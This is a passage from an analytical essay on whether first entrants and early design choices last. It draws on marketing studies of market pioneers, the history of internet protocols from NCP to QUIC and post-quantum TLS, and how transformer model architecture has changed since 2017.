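The four pioneers that still led were Crisco shortening, Coca-Cola, Bell telephones and RCA colour televisions. Golder and Tellis thought only Crisco clearly owed its position to being first. Pioneers of durable goods failed more than twice as often as other pioneers, probably because their technology changed more.

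The sample favours pioneers. It contains only well-established products, and Golder and Tellis included seven because they had famous pioneers. With only 36 categories, four leaders would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 25%, even if the sample were random.

A failure rate also depends on the length of time it covers. Half of the pre-war pioneers entered before about 1874, so a 50% failure rate means that many survived for more than a century. The post-war pioneers had typically been in business for about 28 years, and 44% had already failed. If both groups had failed at the same constant yearly rate, only about 9% of the pre-war pioneers would have survived to 1990. This suggests that most failures come early and that firms which survive the first decades tend to last. But historians may also have forgotten some of the earliest failures, which would make the pre-war pioneers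 look more durable than they were.

Market leadership was much shorter than survival. In the 16 post-war categories, pioneers led for a median of five years.

### Why earlier surveys favoured pioneers

Earlier research had found that pioneers did much better. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* reports that several studies of PIMS, a database of surveys of existing businesses, found average market shares of about 30% for pioneers, 19% for early followers and 13% for late entrants. Almost half of the pioneers in PIMS led their markets.

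A survey of existing businesses, such as PIMS, leaves out every pioneer that has failed. Golder and Tellis found an average market share of 10% for their 36 pioneers, counting the 17 that had failed as zero. The average for the 19 survivors alone was 19%, so leaving out the failures closes about half of the gap between their figure and the PIMS average.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how PIMS identified pioneers. It asked someone at each business whether the firm was "one of the pioneers", and 52% said yes, including people at firms that competed directly with each other. Employees may not know which firm came first decades earlier, and those at a successful firm are likely to remember it as the pioneer. A company called MITS sold personal computers before Apple did, but many people think of Apple as the pioneer.

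*Advertising Age* listed 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 of which still led in 1983. The list was also popular as evidence that pioneers keep their lead, but few of these brands had been first in their markets. Golder and Tellis traced the pioneers in 12 of the categories and found that six had failed and only one, Crisco, led its category at the time of their study.

The surveys may have mistaken early leaders for pioneers. An early leader is the firm with the largest market share when sales of a new product begin to grow quickly. These firms entered the market an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8% had failed, 53% still led, and their average market share was 28%, close to the figure for pioneers in PIMS.

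First developers can be either pioneers, who made the first version on sale, or early leaders, who made the first widely used version. Pioneers rarely kept the lead, but early leaders kept it about half the time.

The comparison does not show that firms should wait to enter a market. An early leader has by definition already beaten its rivals, while a pioneer has only entered. In a commentary published alongside Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, the marketing scholar Steven Shugan points out that many firms try to enter late and never produce anything good enough to sell. The failure rates do not include those firms.

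### Pioneers of industrial products

In a sample of American industrial goods, 66% of the 167 pioneers were still in the market after ten years, compared with 48% of the 267 early followers (firms that entered in the first year the pioneer had competition). The sample came from the *Thomas Register*, an annual buying guide, and covered 167 product categories that started between the 1960s and the 1980s.

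Some of the pioneers' advantage came from having the market to themselves. When survival is counted from the year the first competitor arrived, their lead in ten-year survival falls from 18 percentage points to 7. That smaller lead could be due to chance, but the lead is statistically significant after adjustment for other differences, such as firm size and industry growth.

87% of pioneers survived five years and 66% survived ten, so they left the market at an average rate of about 2.7% a year in the first five years and 5.4% a year in the next five. Early followers left at about 7% a year throughout.

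These results are compatible with Golder and Tellis's 47% failure rate, which covers the whole life of each brand. Golder and Tellis compared pioneers with early and current market leaders but not with ordinary followers, so their figures cannot show whether pioneers fail more often than followers. The industrial sample also included only markets that lasted at least ten years, so it missed pioneers whose product disappeared quickly.

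Many of the industrial categories were also very narrow. The 1999 *Thomas Register* had separate headings for 128 kinds of light, including aisle lights and airport lights. The first maker of a new kind of light takes less of a risk than the first maker of something unfamiliar. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, analyzed the two situations separately. In markets for incremental innovations, 184 pioneers survived at significantly higher rates than 298 early followers. In markets for really new products, 55 pioneers did no better than 101 early followers, although the sample may have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

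### Whether Xerox was first

Golder and Tellis classified Xerox as a late entrant to the copying machine market and 3M's Thermofax, on sale from 1950, as the pioneer. According to a 1959 *Business Week* article they quoted, Xerox would face about 30 competing manufacturers. Lieberman and Montgomery disagree in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, where they regard Xerox as the pioneer of a different product, the plain-paper copier.

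With only 36 categories, such decisions noticeably change the results. Counting Xerox as a pioneer raises the number of pioneers that still led from four to five, and their share from 11% to 14%. One could argue the same for Polaroid, which Golder and Tellis did not count as the pioneer because of an instant camera from 1864. Counting both raises the share to 17%.

Golder and Tellis defended their broad categories by arguing that narrow ones would make the theory impossible to disprove. Any market leader is the pioneer of something if the category is small enough. But a broad category can group products that have little in common except their purpose.

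The counts also depend on how widely a product must be sold to qualify as the pioneer. Golder and Tellis counted Trommer's Red Letter, sold in Brooklyn in 1961, as the pioneer of light beer. An earlier study that required national distribution used Miller Lite, which arrived 14 years later and became the market leader. The earlier researchers knew of no pioneer in their categories that had failed.

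### How often the first version became the standard

A design can outlive its firm if others copy it. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that copying a patented innovation cost about 65% as much as developing the original. Imitators copied 60% of such innovations within four years.

Some researchers have studied dominant designs, the versions of a product that most makers in an industry come to adopt. Anderson and Tushman (1990) followed three American industries through successive technical breakthroughs: cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. After a breakthrough, makers typically tried many competing designs. Where patents were not important, the industry then generally settled on a single standard.

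In each of these industries, the dominant design was a later version of the breakthrough, and it was never the most technically advanced version available at the time. Most of the technical progress came before the dominant design emerged.

These findings count against the idea that the first version of a technology usually becomes permanent. However, a later version can keep many of the first one's details. Underwood's typewriter of 1897 had a different arrangement of typebars from Sholes's but used his keyboard. A study of whole typewriters would count this as a new design replacing the old one and would not show that the keyboard had lasted.

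Some products never acquire a dominant design, a possibility that ordinary statistical models of waiting times exclude. Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy (2006), in *The emergence of dominant designs*, studied 63 office products and consumer durables with a model that estimates separately whether a dominant design will appear and how long it will take.

A dominant design was more likely where the product was easy to copy, was less radically new, and involved more research and development. It was also more likely where network effects were weak, which is surprising because in Arthur's model the benefit of joining other users pushes everyone towards one technology. Perhaps strong network effects give each firm a reason to defend its own incompatible standard, since the winner could take the whole market.

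Even a dominant design may not last. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) reviews empirical studies of such designs. According to one of them, aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942 and motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Both then became more varied as people found more uses for them, while helicopters became less varied as makers converged on a single rotor and two turboshaft engines.

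### Whether better products overtake early leaders

If network effects protect early leaders, it should be hard for a better product to displace them. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) tested this in *Does Quality Win?* across 19 categories of personal computer products and services, including word processors, spreadsheets and web browsers. Their data ran from the early 1980s to the late 1990s. They measured quality by converting computer magazine reviews into scores out of ten.

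Tellis and colleagues found that market leadership changed often, and that these changes closely followed changes in quality. The best products came to dominate, whether or not they had been first. In a later summary, they wrote that a better product took three to five years after entry to become dominant. Network effects also influenced market share, and they strengthened the effect of quality.

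An example shows how this is possible. Suppose everyone uses product A when a better product, B, appears. Each time people replace their product, 30% judge quality for themselves and choose B. The other 70% ask three colleagues what they use and copy the majority. B's share after each round of purchases is then 30%, 45%, 60%, 75%, 89% and 98%, because more and more of the colleagues already have B. If the 70% instead chose between A and B at random, B's share would never exceed 65%.

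Tellis and colleagues argue that a market with both buyers who judge quality and buyers who copy others will converge on the better product. In this example, that happens only if more than one buyer in nine judges quality. If only 10% do, B's share stops at about 17%, because the copiers too rarely meet two users of B. Network effects can therefore speed up the replacement of an early leader or prevent it, depending on the share of buyers who judge quality for themselves.

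Ratchford accepts that the evidence is impressive but argues that the sample leaves out the hardest cases, because it contains only products that firms thought worth launching. A firm that expected network effects to defeat its product would not have launched it, so the product would not appear in the data. As a counterexample, he cites Microsoft's DOS and Windows, which had dominated operating systems for more than 25 years although they were not demonstrably better than Macintosh or Linux.

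The study treated Windows and Macintosh products as separate markets, so it could not test the rivalry between the two platforms. A Mac user choosing between two word processors did not have to change computers. The results are therefore better evidence about competition within a platform than about whether users can switch platforms.

Results for other products are mixed. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, repeated the test with data on American video games from 1995 to 2007. They confirmed that quality and network effects both matter, but found that their influence changes over the life of a product generation.

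In *First In, First Out?*, a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy (2004) found that network effects shortened the survival of pioneers on average, but lengthened it for radically new products and for technologically intense ones. Network effects also helped large pioneers more than small ones. A head start in a market with network effects is valuable only if the pioneer can use it to gain many users.

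### What a count of design choices would need

None of these studies measures how often individual design choices last. Brand histories and market shares cannot show this, because rivals may copy a failed firm's design and a surviving firm may redesign its product completely. For example, Ratchford mentions that Microsoft made its Excel spreadsheet compatible with Lotus, the earlier leader, so not every choice Lotus's developers had made disappeared when Lotus lost the market.

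Studies of dominant designs come closer to counting how often first designs last, but Murmann and Frenken found that these studies differ in what they examine. Some cover a whole product and others cover one component, such as the chip inside a computer, so the same product can look stable in one study and unstable in another.

A better dataset would start with all the products that appeared in a given year, including those that soon failed, perhaps drawn from old trade catalogues. Researchers would record each product's main design choices before looking up what happened to those choices. They would also need evidence of what other developers proposed at the time, to judge whether each choice was contingent. They could then record when each choice spread, acquired an added layer or went out of use. Choices still in use would count as having lasted at least until the present.

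The hardest problem is deciding what counts as one choice. Sholes's typewriter had a keyboard layout that survived and a circle of typebars that did not, so half of its design choices lasted if each of these counts as one choice. If the position of each of the 26 letters counts separately, there are 27 choices including the typebar arrangement, and the 23 letter positions that survived make up 85% of them.

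Murmann and Frenken propose reducing this problem by mapping how many of a product's functions depend on each component, because a component that affects many functions is hard to change successfully. Researchers could then count the choices on which most of the product depends separately from minor details. They would have to redraw the map as the technology developed, however, because a choice such as the railway gauge affects more components as people build around it.

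## Internet protocols: which first choices can still be changed

The internet's designers drew a rough map of this kind when they divided the network's work into layers. A protocol is a set of rules computers use to exchange data, and the protocols in each layer rely on those in the layer below. When someone opens a web page, the browser writes a request in HTTP, an application protocol. TCP, a transport protocol, splits the request into numbered packets and resends any that go missing. IP, the network protocol, adds the sender's and receiver's addresses to each packet so that routers can pass it from one network to the next. Ethernet or Wi-Fi carries the packet across each link. The top and bottom layers contain many protocols, but the transport layer has only two and the network layer only one, according to the trade publication Cablefax. Engineers therefore picture the layers as an hourglass.

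An early principle kept the Internet Protocol simple. Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, computer scientists at MIT, set it out in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). Suppose one computer sends a file to another. Every link on the way can check for errors, but a machine between two links may still damage the data while holding it in memory. The receiving computer has to check the whole file anyway, so checks inside the network can only save time. Saltzer, Reed and Clark concluded that functions like error checking belong mainly in the computers at the two ends of a connection. On a network that follows this end-to-end argument, two people can try a new application without anyone in between having to change anything.

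### A protocol that one agency could switch off

The ARPANET, the US Defense Department network from which the internet grew, first connected its computers with the Network Control Protocol (NCP). NCP worked only within the ARPANET, while TCP/IP could join computers on different networks. The RFC Editor's official *NCP/TCP transition plan* of November 1981 set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch to TCP/IP.

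Few machines had to change. InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* gives the often-quoted figure of about 400 hosts (connected computers). But the network's directory of 28 January 1983 listed only 200 ARPANET addresses, according to a recount by the trade publication BTW Media. Some computers had more than one address, so the true number was probably closer to 200 than to 400.

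The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the ARPANET, did not own most of these computers, but it controlled the switches that connected them. On 1 October 1982 the switches rejected all NCP traffic from noon to 4 p.m. A notice at Carnegie Mellon University, preserved in self-issued.info's *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (1982), warned users that they would not be able to reach hosts that had only NCP. The agency then announced two 24-hour tests. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, had spent about four years getting people to write TCP/IP software for as many operating systems as possible before he began to push for a compulsory changeover in late 1981 or early 1982. From then on, hosts "had to change or drop off the net", as Cerf (2009) recalled in the mailing-list discussion *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*. Another participant remembered that a simple patch to the switches made NCP fail.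 The operators could easily have reversed the patch, but they did not advertise this.

The ARPANET's switch from NCP to TCP was less sudden than its reputation suggests. In January the agency published a list of 44 addresses that could keep using NCP, most of them until 1 February and the last until 1 May. Meanwhile, the University of Delaware forwarded mail between NCP and TCP users. On 22 February, Smallberg (1983), in *Who Talks TCP?*, tried all 234 addresses whose owners claimed to offer remote login over TCP, and 181 accepted the connection. Even so, the ARPANET gave up NCP, its first host protocol, within a few months of the deadline, so NCP counts as a first choice that was replaced.

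### Four billion addresses

An address in IPv4, the version of IP that the ARPANET adopted, has 32 bits, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different addresses. That is fewer than one for each person alive today, but it looked like plenty in early 1983, when the directory listed 328 addresses across all the connected networks.

The designers also reserved some addresses for future use without defining that use. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) reports that software and equipment came to treat these addresses in different ways, and that engineers have never managed to reclaim a block of 268 million of them, one-sixteenth of all IPv4 addresses.

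Most homes and offices get around the shortage by sharing an address through network address translation (NAT). A home router has one public address and gives each device a private one that is valid only inside the house. If two laptops contact the same website, the router replaces both private addresses with its public address and gives each connection a different port number, a 16-bit label that TCP already used to tell connections apart. When a reply arrives, the router looks up the port number and forwards the packet to the right laptop. One public address can in principle support about 65,000 simultaneous connections to the same server.

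Network address translation (NAT) makes it hard for an outside computer to start a connection to a device on a home network, because the router has no entry for that connection yet. Games and video calls that connect users directly needed further workarounds. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on internet standards, warned that general-purpose workarounds would increase everyone's dependence on NAT.

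The lasting remedy was the longer, 128-bit address of IPv6, which engineers first specified in December 1995. An IPv4 packet has only 32 bits for each address, so a computer that supports only IPv4 cannot reply to an IPv6 address, even if the computer at that address supports both versions. IP packets begin with a version number that should have helped to introduce new versions, but some equipment handled packets without checking it. IPv6 therefore also needed a new label in the Ethernet layer below.

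The first plan for moving from IPv4 to IPv6 was for every computer to run both versions for a time, after which IPv4 could be retired. But a website that added IPv6 reached nobody new, because all its visitors already had IPv4. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) finds little effect from tax incentives in Japan and South Korea or from government mandates in Belgium and Singapore. Adoption did not grow significantly until a few years after several of the regional registries that hand out IPv4 addresses had run out of them.

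Website owners also feared that visitors with faulty IPv6 equipment would blame the site and go to a competitor. In June 2011 Google, Facebook, Yahoo and many others therefore turned on IPv6 together for 24 hours. Few problems appeared, and in June 2012 thousands of sites turned IPv6 on permanently. At that time, under 1% of Google's users reached it over IPv6. That share rose to 12% in June 2016 (CircleID, *Google’s IPv6 Stats Hit 12% on Fourth Anniversary of World IPv6 Launch*, 2016) and 50.10% on 28 March 2026 (Ford, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, 2026).

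Other measurements give lower figures. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that IPv6 carried 29.54% of requests in the third quarter of 2026 on the network of Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), the network engineer Randy Bush pointed out that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at the Seattle internet exchange, where many networks connect. Google's figure describes people using its services, while the other two include automated traffic. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) adds that adoption varies widely between regions. The 32-bit address therefore counts as worked around, and its intended replacement has run beside it for three decades.

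### Why the middle of the hourglass is hard to replace

In *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture* (2011), Saamer Akhshabi and Constantine Dovrolis use a model to explain why the middle layers last longest. In their model, a protocol gets its value from the protocols in the layer above that use it. Two protocols in the same layer compete if largely the same protocols in the layer above could use either, and a protocol that is much less valuable than its competitor is likely to disappear.

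Protocols in the top layer are specialised, so they seldom compete or disappear. HTTP largely replaced FTP, an older protocol for transferring files, only because the two did similar work, according to Tom's Hardware's *How The Internet Got Its Hourglass Shape*. Lower down, protocols are more general and compete for the same users. Suppose protocols worth 1,000 in total depend on IP and protocols worth 10 depend on a rival. The rival has a hundredth of IP's value and will probably disappear before it can attract more. Protocols below IP can coexist. Ethernet and Wi-Fi, for example, both carry IP, so they get the same value from it and neither drives out the other.

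This resembles Arthur's model of competing technologies, except that value comes from the layer above instead of from earlier adopters. Dovrolis likewise told Georgia Tech that the survivors are often "lower-quality protocols that were created early" and had the right connections.

When Akhshabi and Dovrolis presented the paper, some of the audience said it did not even approximate reality, according to Boston University's *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011). The model does explain why nobody has displaced IPv4 outright. It also suggests why IPv6 survived its years of low use, since TCP and HTTP run over either version, which gives both some value. However, it does not account for an authority such as the Defense Communications Agency. NCP was in the middle of the ARPANET's layers and every application depended on it, but a newer protocol still replaced it.

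### How TCP stopped changing

TCP's designers left room for extensions. Under the end-to-end argument, only the two computers at the ends should need to understand these extensions, because routers only need to read the IP address. But companies have since installed many middleboxes, machines that look further into each packet, such as NAT routers, firewalls and devices that speed up traffic. Their makers wrote rules for the TCP packets they knew, and many middleboxes remove an unfamiliar extension or discard the whole packet. Engineers call this loss of the ability to change a protocol "ossification".

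For *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* (2011), Honda, Nishida and colleagues asked volunteers to run a program that sent unusual TCP packets over about 150 network paths and recorded what happened to them. They concluded that engineers could still extend TCP, but that middleboxes severely limited the design of any extension. They quoted an earlier finding that "IP options are not an option" and regarded extending IP, the layer below TCP, as already hopeless.

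Even rare failures can prevent an extension from being deployed. TCP Fast Open saves time by sending data in the opening packet of a connection. Thomson and Pauly report that very few network paths rejected it, but that engineers could not deploy it because it depended on nearly all paths accepting it. Multipath TCP, which can use a phone's Wi-Fi and mobile connections together, had better prospects because the connection continues as ordinary TCP if a middlebox removes the extension.

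Ossification can also lessen over time. In 2001 engineers standardised a way for an overloaded router to mark packets as a warning instead of dropping them. Some home routers crashed when they received marked packets, and firewalls began to remove the marks or block the traffic. In the late 2000s the makers of server software took the safer approach of having servers use the feature only if the other computer asked for it. According to Thaler, support among the million most popular web servers rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 11% in 2011 and 65% in late 2014. By then the risk of broken connections had fallen sharply, but no one would benefit until routers started marking packets.

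Google took a different approach with QUIC, a transport protocol it began developing in 2012. A separate new transport protocol would have failed because many middleboxes pass only TCP and the simpler UDP, so QUIC puts its packets inside UDP packets. UDP adds little more than port numbers, which left QUIC's designers free to write their own rules for resending lost data. They also encrypted nearly all of QUIC's control information, including the packet numbers. A middlebox can still block UDP entirely, and the browser then goes back to TCP, but the way a middlebox handles QUIC packets cannot depend on the encrypted details.

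HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, runs over QUIC instead of TCP. HTTP/3 carried 20.17% of requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, down from 22.98% a year earlier. Much of the fall may be due to automated requests, which grew from 30% to 35% of the total. If no bot used HTTP/3, its share of human requests would have fallen only from 33% to 31%. TCP still carries most of the other requests, so it counts as a first choice that has been kept.

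QUIC restores part of the end-to-end argument by using encryption to prevent interference that early engineers expected network operators to avoid voluntarily. But the argument no longer describes the whole internet. NAT and firewalls still limit which connections are possible. When a site uses a company such as Cloudflare, the visitor's encrypted connection ends at that company, which decrypts the request and may make a second connection to the site's own server.

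### Adding encryption to a network built without it

The original TCP/IP and HTTP protocols sent everything in readable form, so anyone who controlled a router along the route could read a page or alter it. In the mid-1990s the browser company Netscape added an encryption layer between HTTP and TCP so people could send credit card numbers safely. HTTP on top of this layer is called HTTPS, and a later version of the layer is called TLS.

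For years, websites used HTTPS mainly for shopping, banking and login pages. A site needed a certificate to prove its identity, and certificates usually cost money and took some effort to install. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free certificates automatically. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted page "not secure", which gave the remaining sites a reason to switch.

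HTTPS accounted for 95.10% of all requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026. Among requests from people, the share in June and July was 98.60%, according to TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), with China well below most other countries at 86.79%. Because these are shares of requests, busy sites count for more than neglected ones, and the share of websites using HTTPS would be lower.

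A site that adopted HTTPS gained security at once with every browser that supported it, and none of the routers in between had to change. Engineers had also designed IPsec, which encrypts data at the network layer, and some early advocates of IPv6 promoted it as more secure because it required IPsec. But ordinary web traffic relies on TLS. In 1984, Saltzer, Reed and Clark had used encryption as one of their examples, arguing that a network that encrypted data for its users would have to be trusted with their keys.

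IP and TCP still encrypt nothing, so the original choice has been worked around, not changed. TLS, the layer added to provide encryption, has also begun to become hard to change. A browser used to announce the highest version of TLS it supported, and the server was supposed to reply with the highest version they shared. Many servers and middleboxes instead broke off the connection when the version number was unfamiliar. The designers of TLS 1.3 therefore stopped relying on that field. A browser offering version 1.3 still writes 1.2 there and lists the real version in an extension.

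### Why post-quantum encryption spread in four years

Before two computers can encrypt their traffic, they have to agree on a secret key over a connection that others may be watching. The usual key-exchange methods rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody is known to have such a computer, but an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it later if one is built. Engineers are therefore already switching to post-quantum methods, which they expect to resist attacks by quantum computers.

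The share of human web traffic on Cloudflare's network that used post-quantum encryption rose from 29% at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) to 52% by the end of the year (Cloudflare, 2025). Across all requests, including those from bots, the share rose from 32.04% in the third quarter of 2025 to 57.30% in the same quarter of 2026. The 2026 share is nearly twice that of IPv6 on the same network, although IPv6 had a 27-year head start.

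Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key exchange across its whole network in October 2022, according to PPC Land, but use grew quickly only when the major browsers turned it on by default. These few decisions were enough because the key-exchange method in TLS is replaceable. At the start of each connection, the browser lists the methods it supports and the server picks one. A browser that offers the new method still works with an old server, so browsers and servers can be upgraded separately. Google and Apple make the browsers that most people use and update them automatically, so most users did not have to do anything and probably never noticed.

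The new method is also a hybrid that runs an older key exchange alongside the post-quantum one, so an attacker would have to break both. A site therefore takes little risk by switching early, even if someone later finds a weakness in the post-quantum part.

The figures cover connections between visitors and Cloudflare, which are the easiest part of the change because Cloudflare could turn on post-quantum encryption on its servers for all its customers at once. Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* tracks separately whether its customers' own servers are ready. Email, older devices and companies' internal systems are likely to take longer because no small group of suppliers can update them all. A US executive order sets a 2030 deadline for migration, and Cloudflare aims to finish by 2029, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*.

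### How engineers keep a protocol changeable

TLS 1.2 had a carefully designed way to introduce new versions, but it failed because hardly anyone had used it. Thomson and Pauly conclude that a mechanism for change stays reliable only if people use it regularly. Email has avoided this problem because every message depends on a list of labelled fields, such as the sender and the subject, and developers often add new ones. Mail programs receive unfamiliar fields all the time, so any program that could not ignore them would soon fail.

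Where real changes are rare, engineers can imitate them. David Benjamin of Google proposed a technique called GREASE, in which a browser randomly picks a meaningless option from a reserved set and adds it to the list it sends to a server. A correctly written server ignores the option, but a faulty one breaks the connection, so its makers discover the fault while it is still easy to correct. The technique has exposed errors in some TLS software, but Thomson and Pauly caution that nobody has proved it works more generally. It also tests only a small part of what a real change would need.

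They also recommend giving a protocol a few general ways to be extended, so that each gets regular use, and publishing a short list of the features that will never change, as QUIC's designers did, so that equipment makers know what they can rely on. They recommend encrypting everything else, which keeps middleboxes from depending on it.

Thaler deals with the harder case, in which two versions cannot work together. A flag day, when everyone changes at once, is impractical with many independent users, but coexistence means running both systems, possibly for decades. Meanwhile, the old version may continue to spread, and an attacker can target the weaker of the two. Thaler recommends that planners explain what each group would gain, set measurable conditions for moving to the next stage, and prepare a way to return to the old version. He also thinks an independent organisation should bring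 competitors together, as the Internet Society did for the IPv6 launch.

Coordinated pressure can still work on a smaller scale. Some of the servers that translate website names into addresses mishandled a set of protocol extensions, and other software had long included workarounds for these servers. In 2019 developers and operators agreed on a date to remove the workarounds. The change took enormous effort and made a small number of sites unreachable for most people, but it made the extensions reliable again.

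### What predicts the outcome

The five choices ended up in different places on the scale of fates, mainly because of who had to act before anyone could benefit.

| Early choice | Fate by 2026 | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| NCP | Replaced | Every ARPANET host, under orders from one agency |
| 32-bit addresses | Worked around by NAT, with IPv6 alongside | For NAT, one household or company; to retire IPv4, nearly everyone |
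| TCP | Kept, with QUIC in its place for a fifth of web requests | For an extension, both ends and the middleboxes between them; for QUIC, mainly the two ends |
| No built-in encryption | Worked around by TLS | A website and its visitors' browsers |
| Older key-exchange methods | Being replaced | A browser and a server |

Change was quick when two parties could benefit without waiting for anyone else, or when one organisation could order everybody to act. It was slow when many independent owners had to act first. A protocol's layer matters mostly because it affects how many owners that is. The southern railways' conversion of 1886 fits this pattern, as do the router warnings of 2001, which needed cooperation from both ends of a connection and the routers between them. David's three conditions for lock-in were present in several of these cases, but they do not distinguish a change that needs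 two parties from one that needs millions.

Five prominent cases are too few to establish a rule, and it is easy to count the necessary parties after the outcome is known. Still, if the explanation is right, most websites will keep IPv4 until nearly everyone can do without it. A site that dropped it in March 2026 would have lost roughly half its visitors, if they resembled Google's users, and even at 95% IPv6 adoption it would lose one in twenty. At the average pace since 2016, about four percentage points a year, IPv6 adoption among Google's users would not reach 95% until late 2037.

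## Engineering choices in AI since 2017

A website cannot safely drop IPv4 on its own, but a company that trains AI models can redesign the internals of its next model without anyone else's agreement. If designs last longer when more parties have to act to change them, the internals of AI models should change faster than the formats that connect models to other companies' software. The record begins in 2017, when researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

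### How a transformer works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Most translation systems before 2017 read a sentence one token at a time and updated a running summary, so they could not start on the fiftieth token until they had finished the forty-ninth. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the running summary. In a transformer, each token produces three further lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The model compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, and the results determine how much of each value it uses:

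attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the length of each query. Multiplying *Q* by *K* gives a score for every pair of tokens, and softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A small neural network, called a feed-forward layer, then processes each token separately. The model repeats both steps through a stack of layers, and in training it can work on all the tokens at once.

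### What remains of the 2017 design

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details of their leading models, so a comparison has to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in detail in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Part | Original transformer, 2017 | DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | Change began | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Compares all pairs of tokens | Compares each token with a compressed record of earlier ones | 2019 | Formula kept, full comparison replaced |
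| Position encoding | Adds sine and cosine values to each token | Rotates part of each query and key (RoPE) | 2021 | Replaced |
| Normalisation | Layer normalisation | RMSNorm | 2019 | Replaced |
| Activation function | ReLU | SwiGLU | 2018 | Replaced |
| Feed-forward layers | Dense | Mixture of experts | 2020 | Replaced |
| Tokenisation | Byte-pair encoding, about 37,000 tokens | Byte-pair encoding, about 128,000 tokens | – | Kept, with a larger vocabulary |
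| Optimiser | Adam | Muon for most parts, AdamW for the rest | 2019 | Replaced |

The first transformer had two halves, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Most later language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and Meta's Llama of 2023, have only a decoder.

Position encoding is necessary because attention by itself ignores word order. Vaswani and colleagues tried two methods, found that they gave nearly identical results, and chose sine waves, hoping they would work better on texts longer than those in training. RoPE, proposed in 2021, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score for two tokens depends on the distance between them. *Supernova* (2025) cites experiments in which models with RoPE learned faster and ended with fewer errors than models with either of the 2017 methods. RoPE kept the number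 10,000 from the formula for the sine waves' wavelengths. The test models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) still use it, although developers often choose a larger number for long texts.

Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the model so that they do not grow or shrink from layer to layer. A number that grew by a factor of 1.7 per layer would be about 3 × 10²⁹ times larger after 128 layers. The original transformer normalised after each step, which could make training unstable. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-2 and its successors normalise before each step instead, which allows more stable and faster training. Llama then adopted RMSNorm, a simpler calculation that gives the same quality slightly faster.

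An activation function lets a network represent more than simple sums. The original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, used a smoother function called GELU. Llama used SwiGLU, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input so that one controls how much of the other passes through. SwiGLU performed better in large experiments. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's original designers, proposed it in 2020, a year after he proposed a way to reduce the memory that attention needs, so he was among the first to replace choices he had helped make.

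In a dense model, every token passes through the whole network. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can store more knowledge without a matching increase in computation. The largest version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 49 billion, or 3%, for any one token. Mixtures of experts are older than the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues listed a mixture-of-experts translator among the models theirs outperformed, and from 2020 researchers combined the two designs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another open model, compares leading open models by how many parameters they use per token, which makes sense only if most of them are mixtures of experts.

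The optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Adam and its variant AdamW adjust each parameter separately. Muon, which appeared in 2024, adjusts a whole table of parameters together and evens out the changes so that none dominates. DeepSeek adopted Muon because training was faster and more stable, but rescales the changes so that it can reuse settings from AdamW.

Byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging symbols that often occur together. Vaswani and colleagues borrowed it from earlier translation systems. DeepSeek trained its new model from scratch, so it could have chosen another method, but it reused its previous model's tokeniser with a few additions.

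### Why the replacements settled down in 2023

Llama's combination of RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE is the closest thing AI has to a dominant design. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) uses Llama and GPT-2 as its two standard architectures, and researchers in 2026 still use Llama's as the baseline for new ideas. Llama's design came six years after the first transformer, which fits Anderson and Tushman's finding that industries settle on a version that comes after the original breakthrough.

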